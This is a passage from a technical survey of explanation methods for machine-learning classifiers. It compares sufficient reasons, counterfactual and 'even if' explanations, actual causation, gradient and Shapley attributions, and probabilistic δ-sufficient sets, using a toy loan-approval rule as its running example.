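A complete list of closest worlds was much harder to obtain. The researchers tried to produce one only for the tree ensembles, where thresholds divide each numerical feature into a finite number of intervals. The program ran out of time on 428 of the 3,755 predictions. When it finished, it found an average of 118 closest worlds per prediction and as many as 17,697. A reader could do little with a list that long, however quickly the program produced it.

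They also compared their explanations with the output of three existing tools, each of which returned a single counterfactual input. DiCE searches for inputs in another class that differ from the original in few features. Growing Spheres samples points in rings around the instance, moving outwards until the class changes. The third tool implements Wachter and colleagues' method. The table gives each result first for the tree ensembles and then for the neural networks.

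| Method | Predictions with a verified change of class | Average number of features changed | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 3,754 / 3,755 | 2.3 / 2.1 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Growing Spheres | 3,755 / 3,692 | 3.5 / 9.8 | 5.5 / 27.6 |
| Wachter's method | 3,461 / 3,357 | 20.6 / 20.1 | 41.1 / 4.2 |
| Changes with a support | 3,755 / 3,755 | 2.0 / 2.1 | 2.1 / 0.3 |

The added guarantee didn't generally require more changes. As Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Wachter's method, which minimises the total size of the changes rather than their number. DiCE was a stronger competitor. It was faster on the tree ensembles and found smaller changes on some datasets. For the neural network trained on promoters, a DNA dataset, DiCE changed 4.2 features on average and the new algorithm changed 6.1. The new algorithm can change more features than necessary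 because it stops when it can't remove any from its current set, even though a different set may be smaller.

One could also take a counterfactual from an existing tool and compute a sufficient reason for its new class. Ignatiev and colleagues did this and found that the reason often left out some of the changes the tool had recommended. Those changes were unnecessary, since the values in the reason guarantee the new class without them. On the tree ensembles, 23% of DiCE's counterfactuals and 99% of those from Wachter's method included unnecessary changes.

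On the tree ensembles, the new explanations left an average of 58% of the features free. This figure includes features that the model never uses, which are free for every input. The promoters ensemble is an extreme case because it uses only one of its 58 features. That feature was never free, but the other 57 always were, so 98% of the features were free. Among the features that the ensembles do use, an average of 49% were free.

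Far fewer features were free in the neural networks, 17% on average. In 22% of cases none were, so the explanation covered only the witness. Many witnesses were very close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change in almost any feature can alter the classification. When the researchers moved the witness away from the boundary, without changing any additional features, the share of free features rose to 22% and the share of cases with none fell to 12%. These networks have at most about 1,100 adjustable parameters, so we can infer little from the run times about large models.

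### Advice that fails when other features drift

Following a counterfactual takes time, and other things can change in the meantime. Virgolin and Fracaros study how much trouble this causes. They divide the features into those the advice says to change and those it says to keep, and specify how far bad luck might plausibly move each one. For example, inflation might reduce the value of someone's savings, or a drug might raise a patient's blood pressure.

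In one illustration, a model classifies a patient as having a high risk of heart trouble. Treating a vitamin deficiency is the smallest change that would move the patient into the low-risk class, but normal variation in the patient's body could easily push them back. The patient might do better with a larger change that leaves them further from the boundary between the classes.

In experiments on five datasets, Virgolin and Fracaros found that counterfactuals often failed in this way. The person might then need much more effort than the original advice suggested, or might have no way left to reach the wanted class. Adding a penalty for fragile advice to the search could reduce the problem. The penalty worked much better for the features to change than for the features to keep, where the calculation was slower and less reliable.

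A few test points are not enough to check robustness, because for an arbitrary model, the class of one nearby input gives no information about the class of another. As with the claim about free features, a complete check must cover every nearby input, so people usually sample random points instead.

The support in Ignatiev and colleagues' explanations would help here, because it separates the features B needs to protect from those that can change without affecting the classification. However, the guarantee holds only if every feature in the support keeps its exact present value, which is restrictive for numerical features because the model might tolerate a small change. Virgolin and Fracaros consider limited changes, which are closer to what a person would worry about.

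#### Objections to counterfactual advice

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), argue that advice of this kind depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Another is that the training data can show how a change in income compares in size with a change in another feature. They also point out that a feature may matter in parts of a person's life that the model doesn't account for, and that the lender may replace the model before the person finishes following the advice. Above all, whoever writes the explanation decides which features to mention, which gives the lender a power that the applicant can't easily check.

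Some of these objections have partial answers. Wachter and colleagues already allow for features that people can't change, and they suggest calculating the combined effect of a new income and a change of career, so that the advice describes a realistic future. Virgolin and Fracaros build limits on possible changes into the search. But they still assume that effort is comparable across features and that features are independent, which they concede is rarely fully true. Causal links between features make the independence assumption less realistic, since a new job may change both income and length of employment.

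A support partly addresses the complaint about selective explanations. If the lender has to state which features must stay fixed for the classification to hold, it can't leave out B's job. But it can still choose which of several true explanations to give, and a support doesn't guarantee B the same classification if the lender uses a new model next year.

### "Even if" statements

Suppose the lender tells B, "Even if you had defaulted on a loan before, we would still have refused you." This is a semifactual explanation. It describes a change that makes no difference to the decision, so it comes closer than a counterfactual to the claim that features outside the explanation don't matter.

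How much an "even if" statement establishes depends on how many changes it covers. The lender's sentence covers only one input. A much stronger statement would be, "Even if your employment and your credit history had been different, in any combination, we would still have refused you." This means that {income, guarantor} is a sufficient set for B's refusal. Every sufficient set gives an "even if" statement about all the features outside the set, and proving that statement is as hard as proving that the set is sufficient.

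Alfano, Greco, Mandaglio and colleagues, in *Even-if Explanations* (2024), define a semifactual as an input that has the same class as the instance and is as far from it as possible. This definition has the same weakness as a test that changes all the free features at once. The farthest input that the lender refuses is the opposite of B in all four features, with an income and a guarantor but no job and a past default. The lender still refuses because the bad changes cancel out the good ones. B might conclude that none of the four features matters, when an income alone would have secured the loan.

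Psychologists have some indirect evidence that people draw such conclusions. In *Semifactual "Even If" Thinking* (2002), Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne asked people to think about how the events in short stories might have gone differently. "If only" thoughts made participants more inclined to see an earlier event as a cause of the outcome, and "even if" thoughts made them less inclined. The stories had nothing to do with classifiers, but if people react to a lender's explanation in the same way, a single well-chosen "even if" could persuade them to dismiss a feature that decided the outcome.

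### The causes of A's approval

By the simplest test, something causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, nothing caused the lender to approve A, because A would still have got the loan after losing any one of the four advantages. Philosophers of causation are familiar with this problem, which arises when two causes can each be enough for the same effect.

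Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a series of definitions to deal with such cases. Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use the modified version that Halpern published in 2016. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both hold.
2. Changing the facts, possibly while holding some other variables at their actual values, would remove the outcome.
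3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

A's income fails the second condition. If A loses the income, the guarantor and the clean record still lead to approval, and holding them at their actual values does not change this. Income and guarantor together meet the condition, because the lender would refuse A if both were lost. Losing only one of them would not change the decision, so the pair is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other three pairs, and the four causes of A's approval are exactly A's four contrastive sets.

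This match holds for any classifier whose yes/no features don't influence one another and whose causal model contains only the features and the class. Holding a feature at its actual value then has no effect, because the feature would have kept that value anyway. This leaves the definition of a contrastive set.

The result depends on which version of the definition is used. Halpern and Pearl's definitions from 2005 also let us hold other variables at values they did not have, under certain restrictions. We could then suppose that A had no guarantor. The income would become decisive, so it would count as a cause by itself.

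#### When the order of the checks matters

The second condition matters when the causal model includes steps between the features and the class. Chockler and Halpern use a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause.

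The lender's program could work in the same way. Suppose it first checks for an income and a job, and looks at the guarantor and the default record only if that check fails. For A, the first check succeeds, so the second never happens. If we take away A's income while holding fixed that the second check never happens, the program has no grounds for approval. A's income is now a cause on its own, and so is A's job. The guarantor and the clean record are no longer part of any cause.

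The program still approves the same seven applicants, and A has the same sufficient reasons and contrastive sets. So actual causes can depend on how a program reaches its answer, even though the claim about free features depends only on the answer itself.

#### Explanations built from causes

In Halpern's framework, the facts in an explanation must guarantee the outcome in every situation under consideration. At least one of them must also belong to an actual cause, though the rest of that cause may lie outside the explanation. No smaller set of facts may meet both conditions.

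Chockler and Halpern prove that the condition about causes follows from the other conditions if the features don't influence one another, all combinations of their values are possible, and at least one combination gives a different class. An explanation is then the same thing as a sufficient reason.

Chockler and Halpern contrast Halpern's definition with a stricter one from a 2021 analysis by Mothilal and colleagues, which requires an explanation to contain a whole cause in every situation where it applies. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a candidate needs one vote to win and three people might vote for them. One person's vote is enough to explain a win under Halpern's definition, but under the stricter one the only explanation is that all three voted for the candidate. The stricter definition would also lengthen A's explanations. An income and a job would no longer be enough,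 because neither fact alone nor the pair caused A's approval. The explanation would need a third feature to include one of the four pairs that did.

#### Images, and why there is no tumour

For an image classifier, the features are pixels. Chockler and Halpern treat each pixel as a possible cause of the label and assume that pixels don't influence one another. They admit this is rarely true of real photographs, where an ear in one place makes an eye below it likely, but the assumption makes explanations much easier to compute.

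An image usually has more than one explanation. A classifier might recognise a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Each group of pixels could be enough for the label on its own, like A's two ways of getting a loan. Under Mothilal and colleagues' definition, only the combination of all three groups would count as an explanation.

It is harder to explain why a classifier answers "no tumour" for a brain scan. Hardly any scans from the general population contain a tumour, so the answer for them would nearly always be "no tumour" whatever value a given pixel had, and almost any pixel can look like an explanation. Chockler and Halpern propose considering only patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring the explanation to hold with very high probability. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the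 likely tumour sites. Tumours look light on these scans, so if the smallest possible tumour has a known size, a grid of dark pixels spaced more closely than that could rule one out.

According to Chockler and Halpern, no existing tool for explaining image classifiers could explain an absence, such as why a brain scan shows no tumour. The tools rank the pixels by importance, then add them in that order until they have enough for an explanation. When there is no tumour anywhere in the brain, every pixel is equally important, so the ranking cannot determine which pixels to add first.

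## Sensitivity and attribution scores

Tools that rank pixels by importance rely on attribution scores. A common way to compute a feature's attribution score is to change the feature and measure how much the classifier's score changes, which is the classifier's sensitivity to that feature. Even for the loan rule, it can be wrong to conclude from attribution scores that the low-scoring features can change without affecting the class, or that the high-scoring ones determine it.

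### Ways to measure sensitivity

The gradient of a smooth score $s(x)$ measures the effect of very small changes. Each partial derivative $\partial s/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes when only feature $i$ changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes these derivatives for every pixel of a photograph and interprets a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs little change to affect the score a lot. The counterfactual question is what the score would be if this pixel were slightly different.

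*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) points out that a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values, has the same gradient for every image. The gradient therefore can't show what mattered in a particular image.

Occlusion makes a large change to one part of the input. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covers one part of an image after another with a grey square and records the classifier's output. Each output shows what the score would have been if that part had been grey and the rest had stayed the same.

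One can also replace a whole group of features at once and record the change in the score. Of these tests, only this one can detect features acting together, but $d$ features form $2^d$ groups, so an image has too many groups to try them all.

For yes/no features, switching one feature at a time is enough to find those that belong to every sufficient reason. Determining whether a feature belongs to at least one sufficient reason is much harder. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) prove in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* that this problem is NP-hard even for classifiers in which raising a feature can never lower the class, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

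### A flat score with two sufficient reasons

Suppose the lender computes the score

$$s = 1 - (1 - IE)\,(1 - G(1 - D)),$$

where the letters stand for income, employment, guarantor and default. The score is 1 for the seven applicants whom the lender approves and 0 for the other nine. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial I} = E\,(1 - G(1-D)), \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial E} = I\,(1 - G(1-D)),$$

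$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial G} = (1-D)(1 - IE), \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial D} = -G\,(1 - IE).$$

For A, both $IE$ and $G(1-D)$ equal 1, so every derivative is zero. Occlusion also gives zero for every feature, because the score is linear in each feature separately and each derivative therefore equals the effect of switching that feature from 0 to 1. Both measures show no dependence on any single feature, although A's approval has two sufficient reasons.

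For B, the derivatives are 1 for income and guarantor and 0 for employment and default. The features with nonzero derivatives form B's sufficient reason, {income, guarantor}, because B has only one, and it therefore consists of exactly the features that can each change the class alone. A's two sufficient reasons have no feature in common, so no single feature can change A's class, and all of A's derivatives are 0.

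A's score does change when certain pairs of features change together. The second derivative $\partial^2 s/\partial I\,\partial G$ equals $-E(1-D)$, which is −1 for A. The same calculation gives 1 or −1 for each of A's four contrastive sets, and 0 for {income, employment} and {guarantor, default}. But if the lender had a third, separate route to approval and A also satisfied it, every pair would also give 0, and it would be necessary to examine groups of three.

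This flattening of the score is called saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate it with a small network whose output is $y = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - i_1 - i_2)$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and setting either input to 0 leaves it at 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) formally requires that if an input and a baseline differ only in one feature and get different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. The function $1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$ rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 2$, but its gradient at 2 is zero, which breaks the requirement.

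Shrikumar and colleagues' remedy, DeepLIFT, compares the instance with a reference input and divides the difference in output among the features. If the reference has both inputs at 0, each input of the tiny network gets a score of ½. This removes the misleading zeros, but it doesn't recover the sufficient reasons. Each input also gets ½ in a second network, $y = \max(0,\, i_1 + i_2 - 1)$, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are. Any method that divides the whole difference among the inputs and treats interchangeable inputs equally must give these scores to both networks. The scores therefore can't distinguish the two networks, even though, with inputs of 0 or 1, either input alone guarantees the output in the first and only the two together guarantee it in the second.

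So low sensitivity to each feature separately doesn't mean that the classification will stay the same when the features change together. An applicant like A, whose four advantages each score zero, would be refused after giving up all four.

### Deleting a region or preserving it

Fong and Vedaldi search for informative groups of pixels. A mask $m$ gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it completely. The replacement can be a constant colour, random noise or a blurred version of the image. Let $\Phi(v; m)$ be the altered image and $s_c$ the score for the original class. In the deletion game, the program looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score, by minimising

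$$\lambda\,\|1 - m\|_1 + s_c(\Phi(v; m)).$$

The first term is the amount of image removed, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the preservation game, the program looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced, by minimising

$$\lambda\,\|m\|_1 - s_c(\Phi(v; m)).$$

A deletion region corresponds to a contrastive set and a preserved region to a sufficient set, but a single altered image is stronger evidence for the first than for the second. If altering the deletion region moves the image to another class, this shows that the region can alter the class, because the definition requires only one such change. The region may still be larger than necessary, since the program searches in small steps and can miss the best mask. When the image stays in its class, the preserved region has been shown to keep the class for only one way of filling in the rest.

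The loan rule shows that testing only one set of replacement values for the removed features can be misleading. If "removing" a feature means setting it to 0, the program can preserve A's guarantor alone and the lender still approves. A's default record was already 0, so removing it changed nothing. But the guarantor isn't sufficient for approval, because the lender refuses an applicant with a guarantor, a past default and no income.

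Fong and Vedaldi sometimes describe deletion regions as sufficient, calling a Pekinese dog's face, the upper half of a truck and a spoon beside some chocolate sauce "minimally sufficient parts". The deletion game supports only the claim that the score collapses without them. Similarly, A loses the approval if both income and guarantor are removed, but keeping only those two doesn't guarantee it.

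The deletion game can still reveal what a model relies on. When Fong and Vedaldi edited the picture by hand, removing the spoon lowered the "chocolate sauce" score more than removing the jar of sauce did. The training pictures for that class appeared to contain more spoons than jars. In the truck picture, blurring the back bumper, which another method had highlighted, raised the "truck" score from 0.717 to 0.850.

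The search can also exploit quirks of the network. The program drew swirls along the rim of a cup in one photograph, and in another it put sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. Fong and Vedaldi reduced this problem by penalising irregular masks and shifting each mask slightly at random. They then applied simplified versions of the masks to 5,000 images and found that the scores fell quickly with all three kinds of replacement, so the regions are less likely to be products of one kind of replacement.

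According to *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), the deletion game generally gives sparser explanations than the preservation game, because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than preserving it. Similarly, Ignatiev and colleagues found that, on tabular data, contrastive sets were smaller on average than sufficient reasons.

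### Deletion and insertion curves

Most attribution methods rank all the features, so researchers often test the ranking as a whole. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such tests for images. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the original class. A good ranking makes the curve drop early, so the area under it is small. The insertion test starts from an image without the original detail and adds pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes this curve rise early, so the area is large.

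The tests need different replacements to work well. For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred image, because the classifier might classify an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

A ranking that is good for one test can be poor for the other, even on the loan rule. In the table below, removing one of A's features means giving it the opposite value, and insertion starts with all of A's features reversed. The numbers are the lender's decisions after zero, one, two, three and four steps, where 1 means approval.

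| Order of features for A | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| income, employment, guarantor, default | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| income, guarantor, employment, default | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The first order does better on the insertion test because it completes a sufficient reason in two steps, and the second does better on the deletion test because it completes a contrastive set in two steps. No single order can begin with both, so a poor result on one test doesn't show that a ranking is wrong.

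*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds a related trade-off on images. Deletion gives better scores to maps that mark a few regions sharply, and insertion gives better scores to maps that spread importance more widely. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and stays close to it in the early steps, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from the real one.

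A curve can give solid evidence that some region matters. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an example from the RISE paper in which covering about 4% of the pixels was enough to change a classification. But a curve is a weak test of the claim about free features, because it includes only one input per step, on one path, with one replacement for each pixel.

### Infidelity and the stability of explanations

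Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a set of predictions. Let $\varphi$ be the list of attribution scores and $r$ a random change, so that the altered input is $v - r$. The scores predict that the output will fall by $r \cdot \varphi$, the sum of the changes weighted by the scores. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

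$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\big(r \cdot \varphi - (s(v) - s(v - r))\big)^2\Big].$$

The best attribution depends on which changes one wants to predict. Yeh and colleagues prove that as changes to a single feature shrink towards zero, the attribution that minimises infidelity approaches the gradient. If the changes instead set one feature at a time to zero, multiplying the best attribution by the feature values gives occlusion scores. If they set random groups of features to zero, chosen in a particular way, the same multiplication gives Shapley values, on which SHAP is based.

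For A, four weights of zero have an infidelity of 0 if $r$ switches one feature at a time. If $r$ switches income and guarantor together, the score falls by 1 but these weights predict no fall, so the error is 1. Other weights can't remove this error without getting a single switch wrong, because the single switches are predicted correctly only when all four weights are zero.

Yeh and colleagues also define maximum sensitivity, which is easy to confuse with the sensitivity of a classifier. It is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most some distance $\rho$:

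$$\max_{\|y - v\| \le \rho} \|\varphi(y) - \varphi(v)\|.$$

Maximum sensitivity concerns the stability of the explanation, so a tool that gives the same list of numbers for every input scores zero, however the classifier behaves. Yeh and colleagues accept that such an explanation is useless, so they don't recommend minimising this measure alone. They show that averaging explanations over nearby inputs, in moderation, can reduce both maximum sensitivity and infidelity.

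### The smallest change that alters the class

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, come closer to the claim about free features. They hold an explanation's features fixed and ask how far an adversary would have to move the others to change the class. For an explanation $S$, they measure

$$\varepsilon(S) = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that } f(v + \delta) \neq f(v) \text{ and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for all } i \in S.$$

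One score is the size of the smallest change to the features outside the explanation $S$ that alters the class. A larger value is better. If $S$ is sufficient, no allowed change alters the class, and we can call the value infinite. A second score is the size of the smallest change to the features inside $S$ that alters the class, and here a smaller value is better.

This measure shows how badly an explanation fails. Suppose A's features can take any value between 0 and 1, and the lender approves when the smooth score is above ½. With no features fixed, the smallest change that leads to refusal has length about 0.92. Fixing income and guarantor raises this length only to 1. Fixing income and employment makes it infinite, because the score then stays at 1 however the other features change.

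Finding the true minimum for a neural network is usually infeasible, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with an adversarial attack, a program that follows the gradient towards inputs in other classes. Any input it finds gives only an upper bound on the minimum, because the attack may have missed a closer one. A high value is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that all closer inputs keep the original class. A verifier could give a lower bound, but Hsieh and colleagues considered verifiers too slow and the bounds often too loose.

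They also built a method, Greedy-AS, that chooses features to optimise these measures. It adds features one at a time and scores each by its average contribution when combined with random groups of other features, because two features can look irrelevant separately but matter together, as A's features do. The table shows the area under the curve of $\varepsilon(S)$ against explanation size, averaged over 100 examples. Values are comparable only within a column.

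| Method | Handwritten digits | Photographs | Question texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.0 | 31.6 | 2.13 |
| Gradient | 88.0 | 27.1 | 1.97 |
| SHAP | 75.5 | 18.3 | 1.81 |
| Random ranking | 64.4 | 18.0 | 1.71 |

Greedy-AS was designed to do well on this measure, so its win is expected. More surprisingly, the plain gradient beat SHAP on all three datasets, and SHAP barely beat a random ranking on photographs. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the gradient benefits from not needing a baseline. SHAP used zero as its baseline here, and in their insertion and deletion tests SHAP did much better when the replacement value was also close to zero.

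A zero baseline works especially poorly for images of digits, where black pixels have the value zero. Setting a black pixel to zero changes nothing, just as removing A's clean record changed nothing. But the black areas matter, since a few white pixels at the upper left of a 7 can make it resemble a 9. Greedy-AS marked such areas, while methods that removed pixels by setting them to zero tended to mark only the white strokes.

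### Shapley scores

Shapley scores measure how a feature changes the classifier's average output. Let $a(S)$ be the average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on $S$, with the other features taking independent, uniformly random values. (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues also randomise the free features in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), where a set counts as relevant if keeping it holds the score nearly constant.) The Shapley score of feature $i$ among $d$ features is

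$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big(a(S \cup \{i\}) - a(S)\big).$$

Equivalently, we can fix the features at the instance's values one at a time, record how much the average changes when we fix feature $i$, and average that change over all orders.

For A, the average output starts at 7/16, because the lender approves seven of the sixteen possible applicants, and ends at 1. The Shapley scores must add up to the difference, 9/16. The four features play equivalent roles for A, so each gets 9/64, or about 0.14. Unlike the gradient, these scores reflect that A's features matter, but because they are all equal, they can't show which pairs guarantee approval.

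#### The argument against them

In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), Marques-Silva summarises a stronger objection that he developed with Xuanxiang Huang. They assume that a feature that appears in no sufficient reason should have no importance, and look for small classifiers whose exact Shapley scores conflict with this assumption. Because the scores are exact, the conflict can't come from the approximations that SHAP makes in practice.

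One of their classifiers has four yes/no features. It outputs 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 1, the output is 0. Fixing the first three at 1 guarantees this output, and fixing only two of them doesn't, so {1, 2, 3} is the only sufficient reason. Yet the fourth feature has the largest Shapley score in absolute value, about 0.17 compared with −0.12 for each of the others, even though changing it alone can't change the class.

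The formula produces this score because it also counts cases where the other three features are still random. The classifier can't output 1 unless the fourth feature is 1, so fixing it at 1 raises the average output. The effect disappears only when the other three features are all fixed.

A feature in a sufficient reason can also score zero, as happened in Létoffé and colleagues' models. In one of Marques-Silva's examples, such a feature scores exactly zero because it raises the average in some situations and lowers it equally in others.

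The loan rule contains a milder conflict. Employment and default are not in B's only sufficient reason, {income, guarantor}, but each has a Shapley score of 19/192, or about 0.10. Income and guarantor have scores of about −0.32 each.

#### What one can say in their defence

A defender of Shapley scores can reply that B's job should score 0.10. The lender would approve five in eight of all possible applicants with a job, compared with seven in sixteen overall. The job counted in B's favour, and the positive score reflects that. A sufficient reason for the refusal can't show this, because it lists only what guaranteed the refusal. Shapley's formula doesn't guarantee that a feature outside every sufficient reason will score zero, so anyone who rejects Huang and Marques-Silva's premise can accept their examples and still use the scores.

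This is a fair defence of the scores as descriptions of average effects, but it doesn't help someone who takes the top-ranked features as the reason for the classification. In the four-feature example, that person would name the fourth feature first, even though changing it alone would leave the output at 0. The scores also depend on the assumed distribution. If past defaults were common among applicants, A's and B's scores would change, but their sufficient reasons would stay the same as long as every combination remained possible.

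Applying Shapley's formula to a different function, $a(S)$, which is 1 if $S$ is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, removes the conflict. A feature in no sufficient reason then gets zero, because adding it can never make an insufficient set sufficient. If the larger set were sufficient, it would contain a sufficient reason, and since that reason doesn't include the added feature, it would already lie in the smaller set. For B, income and guarantor now get ½ each, and employment and default get 0. A's features get ¼ each, so A's two pairs still can't be identified from the scores. The calculation also requires knowing which sets are sufficient, and anyone who knows that can report the sufficient reasons directly.

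#### How often selected features are sufficient

Small constructed classifiers can't show how often such problems arise on real data. Marques-Silva reports tests on boosted trees in which a logic-based program checked whether the sets of features returned by the anchors tool guaranteed the class.

| Dataset | Not sufficient | Sufficient, with unneeded features | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
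| Lending | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Marques-Silva reports similar results for LIME and SHAP when the features they pick out serve as the explanation. These figures need careful reading because Anchors are meant to preserve the class on most altered inputs, so an anchor can meet its own standard and still fail this check through one exception. The check also allowed every combination of feature values, including ones that may never occur. Marques-Silva acknowledges that failures were fewer on average in later work that took account of known relations between features.

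## When the class need only stay the same with high probability

An explanation fails the exact test if even one combination of the free features changes the class, so explanations can be very long. Suppose a classifier takes 101 yes/no features and outputs the majority value, and the instance has "yes" for all of them. A sufficient set needs 51 features, because with only 50 fixed, the other 51 could all be "no". If the free features take random values, they are almost never all "no", and fixing just 16 features keeps the class at "yes" about 96% of the time.

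Real classifiers have the same problem. For the sonar data, the average sufficient reason contained about 36 of 60 features. Amoukou and Brunel (2022) argue in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* that exact guarantees often require so many features that the explanation becomes hard to understand. They and many others therefore settle for the weaker claim that the class will probably stay the same.

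### δ-sufficient sets

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, state the weaker claim for yes/no features. Choose a threshold $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and let $z$ be a random input. A set $S$ is δ-sufficient if

$$\Pr_z\big(f(z) = f(v) \;\big|\; z_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \ge \delta.$$

Wäldchen and colleagues call such a set δ-relevant. They give the free features independent, uniformly random values, so the probability is the fraction of combinations that keep the class. Under this uniform distribution, a set is 1-sufficient exactly when it is sufficient. The answer can change under a different distribution.

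For applicant A, who has an income, a job, a guarantor and no past default, the probabilities are:

| Features kept at A's values | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| none | 7/16 |
| income | 5/8 |
| income, guarantor | 3/4 |
| income, employment | 1 |

If $\delta$ is 0.6, income alone is enough. If it is 0.75, any two features are enough, including income and guarantor, the pair that failed the exact test. Above 0.75, only sets that contain one of A's two sufficient reasons are enough.

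### Why fixing more features can lower the probability

All of A's features favour approval, so fixing more of them never makes approval less likely. B was refused despite having a job and a clean record, so fixing more of B's features can make refusal less likely.

| Features kept at B's values | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| none | 9/16 |
| guarantor | 3/4 |
| guarantor, employment | 1/2 |
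| employment, default | 1/4 |
| income, guarantor | 1 |

If we fix only the missing guarantor, the lender refuses everyone except people with both an income and a job. If we also fix B's job, we exclude all the unemployed applicants, whom the lender would have refused. Half of those who remain have an income and get the loan. So {guarantor} is 0.75-sufficient, but the larger set {guarantor, employment} is not.

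Fixing another feature can lower the probability that the class stays the same, because it may remove mostly inputs that kept the class. The probability is therefore not monotone in the set of fixed features. An exactly sufficient explanation, however, stays sufficient when more features are fixed.

We can therefore no longer prove a set minimal by removing one feature at a time. Suppose a classifier reads two dials, each showing a digit from 0 to 9, and outputs yes if both show 0 or neither does. In the instance being explained, both show 0. With nothing fixed, the output is yes for 82 of the 100 combinations, a probability of 0.82. With one dial fixed at 0, the other must also show 0, so the probability drops to 0.1. With both fixed, it is 1. If $\delta$ is 0.8, a search that starts with both dials can't remove either one, so it stops and misses the empty set, whose probability is also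 above $\delta$.

A search that starts with no features and adds the best one at each step can also add useless features. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.95 and the classifier has ten other inputs that it ignores. Adding an ignored input leaves the probability at 0.82, whereas adding a dial lowers it to 0.1. The search therefore adds all ten ignored inputs before it adds either dial.

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, accept this limitation and look for locally minimal sets, from which no *single* feature can be removed. The two dials form such a set. Their example is a decision tree with three features and a threshold of 0.7. Trying to remove the third feature first leaves the other two, but starting with those two leaves only the third, which is also enough.

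In practice, locally minimal explanations may rarely contain a smaller set that also qualifies. Izza and colleagues cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of these explanations contained no such set. When they tested their method on binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals take only two values, the explanations were one third to two thirds shorter than exact ones.

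### The difficulty of finding the smallest set

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that for any $\delta$ from ½ up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-sufficient set of at most $k$ features exists is NP^PP-complete. An NP problem involves deciding whether a solution exists among a huge number of candidates, which here are the sets of features. A PP problem involves deciding whether at least a given share of possibilities has some property, which here is keeping the class. An NP^PP problem can require a search in which checking each candidate is itself a hard counting problem, and "complete" means that no problem in NP^PP is harder.

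Sampling can replace most of the exact counting. Exact counting is hard mainly because the true probability may be extremely close to $\delta$, and few users care about such cases. If it is enough to tell sets with a probability of at least $\delta$ from sets below $\delta - 0.05$, 879 random inputs give the right answer at least two thirds of the time, however many features there are. More inputs make the answer more reliable.

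Finding a small set of features is still hard when the class need only stay the same with high probability. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for $d$ features and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The set of all features is at most $d$ times as large as the smallest, so this result rules out any polynomial-time guarantee much better than listing every feature.

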